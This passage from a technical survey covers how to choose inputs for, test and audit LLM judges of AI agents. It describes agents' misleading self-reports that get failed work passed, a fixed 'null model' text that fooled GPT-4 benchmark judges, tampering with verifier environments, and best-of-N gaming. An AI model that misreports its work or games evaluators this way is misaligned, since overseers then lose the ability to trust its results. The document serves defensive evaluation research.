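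The finished paper gives little sign of such choices. In the same study, an LLM checked projects for four kinds of faulty practice, including this kind of selection. When it read only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 74%, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

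## What an LLM judge should and should not be shown

An LLM spotted research agents' faulty practices more reliably when it saw the logs and code as well as the paper. But more material does not always help a judge, because the evaluated party writes some of it and can choose which of several true versions to submit. For each input, the evaluation's designer needs to know who wrote it and what the judge would lose without it.

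### Sorting the inputs by author

In an agent's trajectory, software records the agent's actions, such as clicks and commands, and its observations, such as the pages and files it opened. The agent writes the reasoning in between. This reasoning and the closing summary make up the agent's self-report. Source documents are the material the agent's work must be faithful to, such as the article it summarizes or the policy that governs a refund.

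| Input | Who writes it | What the agent controls | What the judge loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, grading criteria and source documents | The user, the evaluator or a third party | Nothing, unless it picks the documents | Most of its ability to spot factual errors |
| Finished work, including changed files and databases | The agent | All of it, but this is what the evaluator wants to judge | The object of the evaluation |
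| Recorded actions and observations | Software | What it does and opens | Evidence of how the agent worked and what it found |
| Self-report | The agent | Every word | Explanations that help it recognise some successes |
| Facts about the setting, such as what the verdict will lead to | Whoever sets up the evaluation | Usually nothing | Nothing it needs |

The hardest input to decide whether to show a judge is the self-report, the agent's own account of its work. It helps the judge understand what an honest agent did, but it also lets a dishonest agent persuade the judge to pass work that should fail.

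### How an agent's account changes the verdict

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine judges on 800 trajectories from agents that used websites for tasks such as booking and shopping. The researchers changed only the agents' written reasoning and kept every action and observation the same, so any change in the verdict came from the reasoning. In one case, the user wanted to check in on 30 March, but the agent picked 31 March. The judge caught the mistake with the original reasoning and missed it with the altered reasoning.

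The abstract reports that false positives rose by up to 90%, which is a relative increase. GPT-4o went from passing about 29% of failed runs to passing about 56%, an increase of 27.3 percentage points, or 93.8%. Relative figures can make a small change look large. In one comparison, the false positive rate of another judge, o4-mini, rose by 117%, but this was only 7.5 percentage points because the rate started at about 6%.

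False statements in the reasoning did the most damage. Changing only the presentation usually added 5 to 10 points. This matters for input selection because an evaluated party can change the tone of an account while keeping every statement in it true.

The researchers tried several remedies, and each helped only partly. Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the rise from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini, and from 36 to 32 for a smaller model, Pixtral-12B. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 eight times as much reasoning before its verdict cut the rise by more than a third. But the judges that resisted best also marked more successful runs as failures. The researchers concluded that the remedies mostly made judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from claimed progress.

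An evaluator can also remove the reasoning. This stops the manipulation, but the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised then fell by about 13 percentage points, probably because some actions are hard to interpret without an explanation. Suppose that successes and failures are equally common and that every agent writes misleading reasoning. For o4-mini, removal prevents a 7.5-point rise in wrongful passes but adds 13 points of wrongful failures. It is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful pass does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a wrongful failure. For GPT-4o, misleading reasoning raises wrongful passes by 27 points, so removal would be worthwhile even if it also added 13 points of wrongful failures and a wrongful pass did only half as much harm as a wrongful failure.

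The judges in this experiment were models from 2024 and 2025. A separate model rewrote the reasoning, so the results show what effect a misleading account can have on these judges but not how often agents write one.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they are told the consequences for the evaluated model. Three judges rated a fixed set of 1,520 responses, mostly on whether answers to risky requests were safe. Each judge rated the set once with a neutral prompt and once with each of three added statements: that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

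In the headline result, DeepSeek-R1-32B judged a set of borderline harmful responses from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It marked 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment, a drop of 9.8 points. This was the largest of 72 comparisons on two safety benchmarks, so luck probably contributed to it.

The overall effect was much smaller. The paper counts 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, but that includes comparisons with no change. Its detailed results show that judges became more lenient in 46, stayed the same in 10 and became stricter in 16. On HarmBench, the share of responses marked unsafe fell by an average of 2.7 points. On the other benchmark, WildGuard, it fell by about half a point, and one judge became slightly stricter.

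The more lenient verdicts were sometimes correct. Another judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly marked 10% of safe responses as unsafe with the neutral prompt, but only 7.3% with the added statements. The experiment also lacked a control with an added statement that mentioned no consequences. All three statements tended to soften verdicts on HarmBench, including the one about deployment, which Gupta and colleagues had expected to make judges stricter. Any extra text about an important evaluation might therefore have had a similar effect.

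A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If that is right, reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But the search may have been faulty, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it is surprising that none of them appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

The evidence for a general bias is modest, but the precaution takes little effort. A judge can assess whether a model's answer is safe without information about what will happen to the model, so the evaluator should leave that information out of the prompt.

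### What a judge misses when it sees too little

If an evaluator worried about manipulation shows the judge only the finished work, the judge can miss errors that the source material would reveal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three separate attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

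Kumar and colleagues measured this effect with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims, once without the source document and once with it. The best judge without the source scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. Showing the document therefore helped more than paying for a better model, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

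The source helped on all eleven sets of claims in this test, but on summaries of long documents in another data set it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The results of some of the other experiments also depend on how a judge's complaints are matched to the errors that people had marked. The comparison above is more reliable because it needs no such matching. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions beforehand, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set, so their measurements are better supported than their theory.

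Evaluators often have a reference answer, an example of good work on the same task, and may be tempted to show the judge that answer instead of the source. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy in two tests.

| What the judge saw besides the work | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
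| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A reference works well when only one answer is correct. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, and a true sentence can look unsupported if the reference leaves out its content. Showing the judge the reference along with the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%.

The judge does not need the whole source. When it was given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms. The evaluator's software must pick those sentences, because an agent that picked them could leave out the one that contradicts its work, a form of evidence-view gaming. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from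 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer.

Showing a judge the wrong material can be worse than showing it none. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per sound answer when it was given another question's source document, compared with 12.4 when it saw no source. A judge that sees too little can also make the work worse if the agent acts on its comments. In a test of following instructions, the AI systems' first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After one revision based on comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met only 70%. When the systems were instead asked to revise without any comments, they met 87%, and when they were given a list of the requirements that had actually failed, they met 90%.

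### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

Three verifiers from autumn 2026 are designed to avoid both dangers. They look for evidence themselves and treat the agent's account as claims to check.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a verifier called Sauron for tasks with a detailed list of grading criteria. In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. Sauron then works as follows:

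1. A small model groups the criteria that are likely to need the same evidence.
2. An investigator searches the recorded actions and the final files with short queries, so it never has to read everything at once.
3. It proposes specific claims and states where the evidence for each one is.
4. A separate checker opens that place. It compares exact values mechanically and gives less exact claims to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage.
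5. The verifier accepts a verdict only if checked claims support it. Any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet.

In the example, the saved report listed $1,147 of spending at Amazon, but the account data the agent had retrieved added up to $1,832.48. The report alone would not have revealed the error, because the correct total appeared only in the record of the run.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that operate computers and phones. The verifier explores the device or the recording to learn how the application stores its data before it writes a list of requirements. It checks these through the screen or with code that reads files and databases, and labels each finding as attested or asserted. A file it has read is attested evidence of a change, while the agent's message that it has finished is only asserted. Asserted evidence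 can suggest where to look but cannot by itself establish that a requirement is met. In one case, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Two simpler verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA checked the phone's media storage and rejected it.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the job of checking an agent's work among six model roles. One lists the agent's claims. Another writes the acceptance criteria from the task and a description of the starting files, without seeing the agent's work or account, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to something it has achieved. A third looks for gaps in the criteria and for demands that would reject correct work. The remaining three propose, run and review the checks. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict and gives a full pass only if at least one check examined the delivered files themselves.

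Each team compared its verifier with simpler methods. A verifier's F1 score combines the share of unmet criteria it catches with the share of its objections that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Verifier | What the test measured | Result | Best baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | F1 on 2,586 criteria from 100 tasks | 0.96 | 0.92 | 23% less than the strongest baseline |
| VeriCUA | Share of failed runs passed, in three live environments | 5% to 14% | 15% to 26% | About 2.4 times the tokens of an automatically written test |
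| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Tasks where it picked a correct attempt out of five | 30 of 36 | 24 with the same model, about 28 with another | Tens of minutes per attempt instead of seconds |

These results make the new verifiers look somewhat better than they are. VeriCUA gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of the live runs, and the comparison counts these as rejections, which lowers its rate of wrongful passes. In one of the three environments, VeriCUA recognised 71% of the successes, while an automatically written test recognised 78%. In the test of Agent-as-a-Verifier, a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts was correct. This helps a verifier that gives a few broad verdicts more than one that gives finely graded scores.

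The best evidence for Sauron comes from 637 pairs of runs. Sanayei and colleagues planted a fault in one run of each pair and left the other clean. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs, while an ordinary judge with the full record of each run caught 84% and wrongly flagged 13%. When the agent's claims conflicted with the final files, the ordinary judge flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, so access to all the evidence was not enough. But both the planted faults and the 100 tasks involved a single agent, Claude Opus 4.8, working as a personal assistant.

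Removing the recorded actions lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15. Removing the separate check of each claim lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, so an evaluator with little money might skip that check where the stakes are low. Sauron is not always cheaper than the baselines. On a benchmark where it had to search whole recordings for 21 kinds of error, it cost two to three times as much, although it found more of the errors.

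VeriCUA's results also indicate when a simple judge is good enough. On 1,019 recorded runs, where it could search only what the recording contained, VeriCUA matched human labels 87.2% of the time. A single call to the same underlying model matched them 87.0% of the time, and a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. VeriCUA clearly outperformed a single call to its own model only on the 284 hardest runs, with 70.4% against 57.0%. It used about ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges together.

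Access to a live device made a much bigger difference. On phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict in 45% of runs when it could use only the screen and in 82% when it could also read files and databases. The number of wrongful passes stayed at 3 out of 41. An evaluator with a limited budget can therefore use a single call for easy recorded runs and save the slower verifiers for hard cases and for tasks where they can inspect the result directly.

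### When the record reflects the agent's choices

Even an accurate software record of an agent's actions can be one-sided, because the agent chooses what to do and what to open. In the question about building costs, the assistant had retrieved the three passages, one of which happened to contradict its answer. If its search had missed that passage, a judge that saw only the retrieved material would have had no evidence against the answer.

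Agent-as-a-Verifier wrongly passed work for a similar reason. One task asked for the document fifth most similar to a query. The verifier passed the submitted answer because it matched a ranking in the record, but the agent had calculated that ranking itself and got it wrong. In another task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier checked the result against the database the agent had repaired. A stronger model in the verifier's roles avoided the first mistake but not the second.

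The verifier should instead use material that existed before the agent started. It can recalculate the ranking from the original documents, or compare the repaired database with an undamaged copy that the agent never had. When a requirement concerns a change, *Veritas* instructs its verifiers to compare the state before and after the run, and to let that comparison override anything in the trajectory. If the available evidence can't show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier must report the requirement as unchecked rather than invent a substitute test.

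Where the checks run also matters. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving any task, because the official verifiers ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify. This is tampering rather than input selection, but running the checks in a clean copy of the environment protects against it and against any files the agent happened to leave behind.

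### Checking what reaches the judge

A plan for what to show the judge works only if the software carries it out. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a program that turned records of agents' runs into text for LLM judges. The agents often put an action in a separate data field and left the message empty. The program copied only the messages, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank.

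The existing safeguards did not reveal this. The program had stored a hash of each text (a short code that changes if the text changes), and every hash matched. The matching hashes proved that nobody had altered the texts after the program produced them, but not that the texts were complete.

The judges did not reliably reveal it either. One, based on Claude Opus 5, declined to give a verdict at least once on every blank step. GPT-5.6 Terra reported errors in 20 of the 26 blank steps where the missing action was wrong and in 13 of the 27 where it was correct, without seeing the action in any of them. Such a judge would probably fail a null test, in which the evaluator submits work with no content.

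The missing actions also produced a misleading research result. The pipeline was meant to test whether a judge finds more errors when it sees the whole run instead of only the steps up to the one it is judging. With the incomplete texts, the Claude judge flagged 15 more of the 30 wrong steps and 2 more of the 30 correct ones when it saw the whole run. After Xia and colleagues restored the actions, it flagged only 2 more wrong steps and no more correct ones. Most of the apparent benefit had come from later messages supplying information missing from the blank step.

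They propose four requirements, each with a test that an evaluator can run without paying for any real judgments.

| Requirement | Test | What went wrong in this pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the judge needs survives the conversion to text | Convert a step with an empty message and an action in a separate field, then compare the text with the record | The program left out every such action |
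| The checks cover every rule | Break each rule on purpose, in both directions | Two separately written checkers both accepted a result that belonged to no action |
| A failed check stops the evaluation | Make a check fail, then try to continue | A stand-in for the judge received a text from a failed run of the program |
| The judge reads exactly what the software checked | Change a file after the last check | The stand-in read the changed file |

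With added controls, the pipeline stopped 18 of 19 planted faults before the stand-in read anything. The other was an outdated script that never ran. Xia and colleagues knew the code when they planted the faults, and they studied only one pipeline with 30 trajectories, so the tests might catch fewer problems elsewhere. The first test is still worth running on any system that converts an agent's record into text, because it takes little work and the fault it detects can invalidate every verdict.

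### A specification for one task

Suppose a company gives an agent this task: "Cancel Maria's hotel booking for 12 May if cancellation is free. Enter the refund in the travel budget and email Maria the amount. Change nothing else." Before the run, the evaluator writes seven criteria from the task alone:

1. The terms of this booking allow free cancellation.
2. The booking system lists the booking as cancelled.
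3. The travel budget contains the correct refund.
4. The email to Maria gives the same amount.
5. The agent checked the terms before it cancelled.
6. No other booking or budget entry changed.
7. The hotel has released the room.

The evaluator cannot see the hotel's own system, so it marks the seventh criterion as unchecked and leaves it to a staff member. It then divides the inputs as follows.

| What the evaluator does | Input | Reason |
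|---|---|---|
| Shows at the start | The task, the criteria and a list of the evidence that the judge can open | The judge needs to know what the work must satisfy and where to look |
| Shows at the start | The email to Maria | It is part of the finished work |
| Withholds until the judge has a provisional verdict | The agent's reasoning and closing message | They may point to evidence but cannot replace it |
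| Withholds throughout | The name of the agent, its earlier scores and what the verdict will lead to | The judge doesn't need them, and they may bias it |
| Leaves for the judge to fetch | The terms attached to this booking | The agent may have opened a different page |
| Leaves for the judge to fetch | Copies of the booking system and budget from before and after the run | They show what actually changed |
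| Leaves for the judge to fetch | The recorded actions, with times | Only these show whether the agent checked the terms first |

Before the judge starts, a program checks that the searchable record contains every action the agent took, and stops the evaluation if any are missing. The judge must cite a specific piece of evidence for each criterion. The agent passes if the evidence supports all six criteria that the judge can check, and fails if the evidence contradicts any of them. Otherwise, the judge gives no verdict.

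Suppose the agent opens the hotel's general terms, which promise free cancellation until two days before arrival. It then cancels the booking, enters a refund of €240 and emails Maria the same figure. The judge fetches the terms of Maria's booking and finds that she had a discounted rate with a €40 cancellation fee. The agent therefore fails the first and third criteria, and the provisional verdict is a fail.

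The judge then reads the agent's closing message. If the agent writes that the hotel waived the fee by email, the judge looks for that email and changes its verdict only if it finds it. If the agent just repeats that cancellation was free according to the hotel's terms, the judge keeps its verdict, even though the page the agent read was genuine.

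## Checking that an LLM judge responds to the work itself

Even when an LLM judge is shown the right material, its verdict can depend on something else, such as which answer comes first or how confident an answer sounds. An evaluator can test for this by giving the judge inputs for which the correct verdict is obvious. Each test changes something that should not affect the verdict, removes something that should, or adds a difference that the judge should detect.

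| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an answer with an exact copy of itself | A tie | The judge favours a position or picks at random |
| Compare two blank answers, then a blank answer with a real one | A tie or no verdict, then a win for the real answer | The judge invents differences or overlooks missing work |
| Give one fixed text in reply to every question | It loses to nearly every real answer | The judge rewards tone or form without content |
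| Pair a good answer with the wrong question | It loses to an answer that fits | The judge doesn't check the answer against the question |
| Judge the same work with and without its self-report | The same verdict | The agent's account affects the verdict |
| Repeat a comparison with nothing changed | The same verdict | Individual verdicts are partly luck |
| Compare a sound answer with a copy that contains a planted error | The sound answer wins in both orders | The judge misses real differences in quality |

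A company that wants an LLM judge to grade a customer service assistant can test the judge by swapping 300 good answers between questions, so that a question about refunds gets a good answer about passwords. The swapped answers are as fluent and polite as before, so a judge that still scores them highly is grading style. The paired questions should be on clearly different subjects, because an answer such as an offer to pass the customer to a colleague could suit many questions.

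The self-report test works best when the evaluator already knows whether the work is good or faulty. If faulty work fails without the agent's account but passes with it, the account is persuading the judge, as happened in the earlier experiments with rewritten reasoning. If good work passes only with the account, the judge depends on explanations and probably needs a fuller record of what the agent did.

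If a judge can't declare a tie, each position should win about half the time when the judge compares identical answers. Over 300 comparisons, an unbiased judge will usually pick the first position between 44% and 56% of the time. A judge that strongly favors one position may still be usable if the evaluator runs every comparison in both orders and combines the verdicts.

The evaluator should send these tests straight to the judge, because the surrounding software can hide a failure. Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the documentation for the benchmark AlpacaEval, explains that the software gives two identical answers half a win each by rule. The software also reuses a stored verdict when a comparison is repeated, so a repeat test would show perfect agreement unless the evaluator turned off this reuse.

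### Identical and blank answers

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge prefers one of two inputs that don't differ. The paper calls this rate dark current, after the small signal that light sensors produce even in complete darkness. The first version, from June 2026, tested three open models on identical and blank answers. Llama-3.1-8B had a high dark current, while two larger Qwen2.5 models did not.

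A later version separated the blank answers from the rest. One judge had picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank answers, but in none of the 40 comparisons of identical ordinary answers. This shows that a judge can treat identical ordinary answers as ties and still fail on blank ones. The 80 comparisons don't give a reliable failure rate, because they repeated only two prompts, one with empty answers and one with spaces. Blanks occur in practice, as in the faulty pipeline that sent its judges 53 steps with no content. A simple program can catch them before they reach the judge.

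Usami and colleagues ran a larger test of identical answers on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public collection of questions with better and worse answers. Each judge compared the better answer with an exact copy, once with a neutral prompt and once with a strict prompt to pick a winner only if the advantage was material. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B never preferred a copy. In a repeat with two other models, Qwen3.8 also never preferred a copy, and gpt-oss-120b did so twice, both times with the neutral prompt.

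### Noticing real differences

A judge that called every comparison a tie would score perfectly on the tests with copies and pairs of blanks. To rule this out, Usami and colleagues also had the judges compare the better answer with the worse one in both orders, which made 204 comparisons for each prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Preferred a copy (of 102) | Chose the better answer (of 204) | Tie | Chose the worse answer |
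|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 | 177 | 15 | 12 |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B made no mistakes on copies but found the better answer in only 59% of comparisons. (One of its verdicts was unreadable.) With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b made two mistakes on copies but found the better answer 89% of the time. Someone who relied on the copy test alone would choose the wrong judge.

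A judge can also pass overall but do badly on one kind of task. In a run with 485 further tasks, a version of Qwen3.5-35B never preferred a copy, and it chose the better answer in 86% of comparisons with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one. But on tasks that required following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%) with the strict prompt. An evaluator should therefore check the results separately for each kind of task the judge will grade. All these figures rely on the benchmark's labels for which answer is better, which Usami and colleagues did not check independently.

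Programs can be paired so that the correct verdict is certain. For 96 small programming tasks, the same study paired a correct program with a differently written one that gave the same result for every permitted input. All three judges called every pair a tie, in both orders. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b also preferred the correct program to a faulty one in at least 95% of comparisons. The programs were simple, so other judges may do worse on real code.

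Pairs of answers with a planted error are better for this test than pairs people have voted on, because a judge can disagree with many votes on close pairs without being at fault. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human votes on answers from 20 strong models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best judges reached 0.17, and team members who judged 200 pairs by hand reached only 0.2.

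### Repeating the same comparison

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts change when everything else stays the same. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 questions from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, at temperature zero, the least random setting.

Three identical runs gave similar overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21% of the questions changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs. From the first run to the second, the results on 56 questions moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes almost cancelled out.

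A rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time when the judge had rated the two answers equal, and about 5% of the time when its verdict had strongly favored one. An evaluator that needs only the average can accept such a judge, but one that uses single verdicts, for example to block a release or flag an unsafe answer, should run each comparison several times and treat a split result as undecided.

Averaging scores still leaves room for selection, because the average varies between runs. The three runs placed the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models. A developer that could choose among them would report 7th place.

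Perfect repeatability isn't the goal either, because a judge can become more consistent by declaring more ties. When Yorke told the judge to give only its verdict, without reasoning first, and dropped some other instructions, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21% to 6%. This was partly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of the questions.

### One text for every question

In 2024, several popular benchmarks used GPT-4 to compare or grade answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question. The text didn't answer any of the questions, so a sound judge should have rejected it nearly every time.

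| Benchmark | Measure | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Wins against a reference model, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Wins against a reference model | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Grade from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers designed the text to mislead the judge, so this was an attack and not input selection. The attack shows that a high score on these benchmarks did not prove that a model had answered anything. Hiding the questions does not protect against this kind of attack, because the researchers prepared the text without using the benchmarks' questions.

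AlpacaEval adjusts its scores so that models don't gain by writing longer answers. The null model's text was short, so this adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

The fixed-text test in the table above would have missed the problem if it had used only ordinary persuasive texts. Zheng and colleagues tried such texts, including a paragraph that praised its own clarity, before they found one that worked. The AlpacaEval judge gave these texts a win rate below 1%.

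Arena-Hard has since changed. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), version 2.0 has 500 difficult questions and 250 creative writing tasks. Yorke reports that its documentation now lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, and that the official scores adjust for style. Lushtaku and colleagues still list judges from the GPT-4 era as the defaults for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, though their software lets users replace them.

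The original text would probably fail against a new judge with a new prompt. Even in 2024, an early version won 76.8% of comparisons with the GPT-4 judge but less than 3% with two Llama 3 judges. But new questions don't fix the weakness, because the text never depended on the old ones, and adjusting for style can help a short text. Only a new attempt can show whether the newer judges resist a text designed for them.

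### What a reference answer adds

A judge without a reference answer has to decide what is true, so it may accept a vague but confident answer. In answer matching, the judge is given a reference and only has to check whether the submitted answer has the same content. An answer that doesn't address the question will match very few references.

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether cheap tricks can still earn credit. They used 3,565 questions from the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. Two models wrote four kinds of answer:

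- plain answers of three or four sentences;
- long answers of 10 to 15 sentences;
- vague answers that could include several candidates when the model was unsure;
- contradictory answers, with the right answer near the start and a wrong one near the end.

Four fairly small models then compared each answer with the reference. They gave either a yes/no verdict or a grade between 0 and 1.

The judges mostly resisted the tricks, which usually lowered the average score. Yes/no verdicts were harder to manipulate than grades. The main exception was the smallest judge, Gemma-2-2B, which gave much higher scores than the others on GPQA Diamond and sometimes accepted every answer in a group. An evaluator should therefore run the fixed-text and wrong-question tests on a small judge even when the judge has the reference answer.

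The detailed results are a little less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that the tricks don't raise scores. The paper tested vague answers on GPQA Diamond in 16 combinations of judge, writer and question type. When judges gave yes/no verdicts, vagueness raised the average score in 5 of them, including 3 with Gemma. When judges gave grades, it raised the average in 7 of the 8 combinations in which the weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the answers. These gains were small, but anyone using a judge that gives partial credit should expect some reward for hedging.

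Averages also don't show how much a party could gain by choosing between versions of each answer. With yes/no verdicts, the judges accepted the vague answer and rejected the plain one on 0% to 9% of the GPQA Diamond questions, depending on the combination. With grades, the vague answer scored higher than the plain one on 13% to 49% of them. A party that could see both scores would submit the vague answer only on those questions and the plain one on the rest.

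A practical rule is to require one final answer and fail any response that gives several incompatible ones. For tasks with many good answers, such as summaries, the judge needs the source document instead of a reference answer, as the earlier comparison showed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes in n independent trials. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we ask which rate p would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

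(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, p is about 1%, which means that a judge that fails once in every 100 cases still has a 5% chance of making no mistakes.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 102 | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 485 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rows for 102 and 485 trials give the limits for the tests on identical answers in which Usami and colleagues found no failures. Failures raise the limit quickly. One failure in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%, and gpt-oss-120b's two failures in 102 trials with a rate of up to 6%. Usami and colleagues had decided in advance to require a limit of at most 5%, so that combination of judge and prompt did not pass, although its observed failure rate was 2%.

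The trials must also differ from one another and resemble the work the judge will grade. Running one pair of answers 300 times tests only that pair. Unreadable verdicts should count as failures, because dropping them would let the evaluator select its own evidence. In one of the study's runs, the judge Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the receiving program couldn't accept. Usami and colleagues reported no accuracy for that judge, rather than salvaging only the favorable verdicts.

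The evaluator should fix the number of trials and the pass mark for each test before testing starts. Otherwise it can keep changing the prompt until the judge passes by luck. If it revises the prompt after a failure, it should repeat the tests on new examples.

### When a party searches for a failure

A failure rate of 1% sounds safe if each party submits one piece of work and can't predict the verdict. It is much less safe under best-of-N selection, because the party then needs only one success. If each faulty version has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is

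1 − 0.99ᵏ

This is about 10% for 10 versions, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

To keep the chance of a wrongful pass below 5% for a party with 100 attempts, the judge's failure rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.05%. An evaluator would need about 5,800 trials without a failure to establish this at 95% confidence. Limiting the number of attempts takes less work for most evaluators.

Even 5,800 trials would not be enough against a party that learns from each verdict. The calculation assumes that the party tries versions at random, but a party that sees the scores can keep what worked best and change what worked worst. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the early version of the null model's text won 2.9% of comparisons judged by the smaller Llama 3 model and 0.4% of those judged by the larger one. After the researchers adapted the text to each judge, it won about 95% with both. A fixed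 test with the early text would have given the larger judge an almost perfect result.

The same study tried keeping the exact wording of the judge's prompt secret and filtering out text that looks statistically unusual. Neither of these simple defences reliably stopped the null model.

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a broader overview. They screened 863 works and reviewed 45 of them. The weaknesses they describe include unintended ones, such as a preference for answers in a certain position, and deliberate manipulation, such as instructions planted in a submission. Their account of how to build a judge includes several safeguards:

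- clear scoring criteria and a fixed structure for the prompt;
- combining the results of several runs;
- calibrating scores and comparing verdicts with human ones;
- testing the judge on altered inputs.

These safeguards make a judge more consistent and easier to check, but they probably help more against accidental errors than against a party looking for weaknesses to exploit. For example, combining several runs removes random mistakes but not mistakes the judge makes every time. The review may miss some recent findings because it accepted unpublished papers only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

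The evaluator can test for adaptation directly by hiring someone to play the evaluated party. The tester gets the same access to the judge, number of attempts and feedback as a real party, and tries to get worthless work accepted. If the tester succeeds, the evaluator can reduce the feedback, allow fewer attempts, or give the final verdict to a different judge that parties can't query. If the tester fails, this suggests only that parties with similar skill and resources would fail too.

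A passing result applies only to the judge that was tested, including its prompt and the software around it. Companies can retire a model or change it without notice, as Lushtaku and colleagues point out, so the evaluator should record the exact version and repeat the tests after any change. The evaluator should also have a person read some of the top-scoring submissions. The null model fooled a GPT-4 judge on hundreds of questions, but anyone who read two or three of its answers would have noticed that they were identical.

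## Auditing a published score for hidden selection

Even when the judge is sound and the evaluator chose the tasks, a published score may be the best of many private attempts. Yang and Chen calculate how many versions a developer could have tested privately before its model's lead over a rival stops counting as evidence that the developer has a better model. Their method doesn't require guessing how many versions the developer actually tested.

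### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Suppose a developer privately scores k versions of a model on a benchmark and submits the best one, which ranks above a rival's model on the leaderboard. An auditor knows which questions each of these two models got right, but not k or how similar the hidden versions are to one another.

The auditor first computes z by dividing the lead by its standard error, the standard deviation of the lead due to noise. If the developer tested only one version, the lead counts as evidence at the usual 5% level when z is above 1.645.

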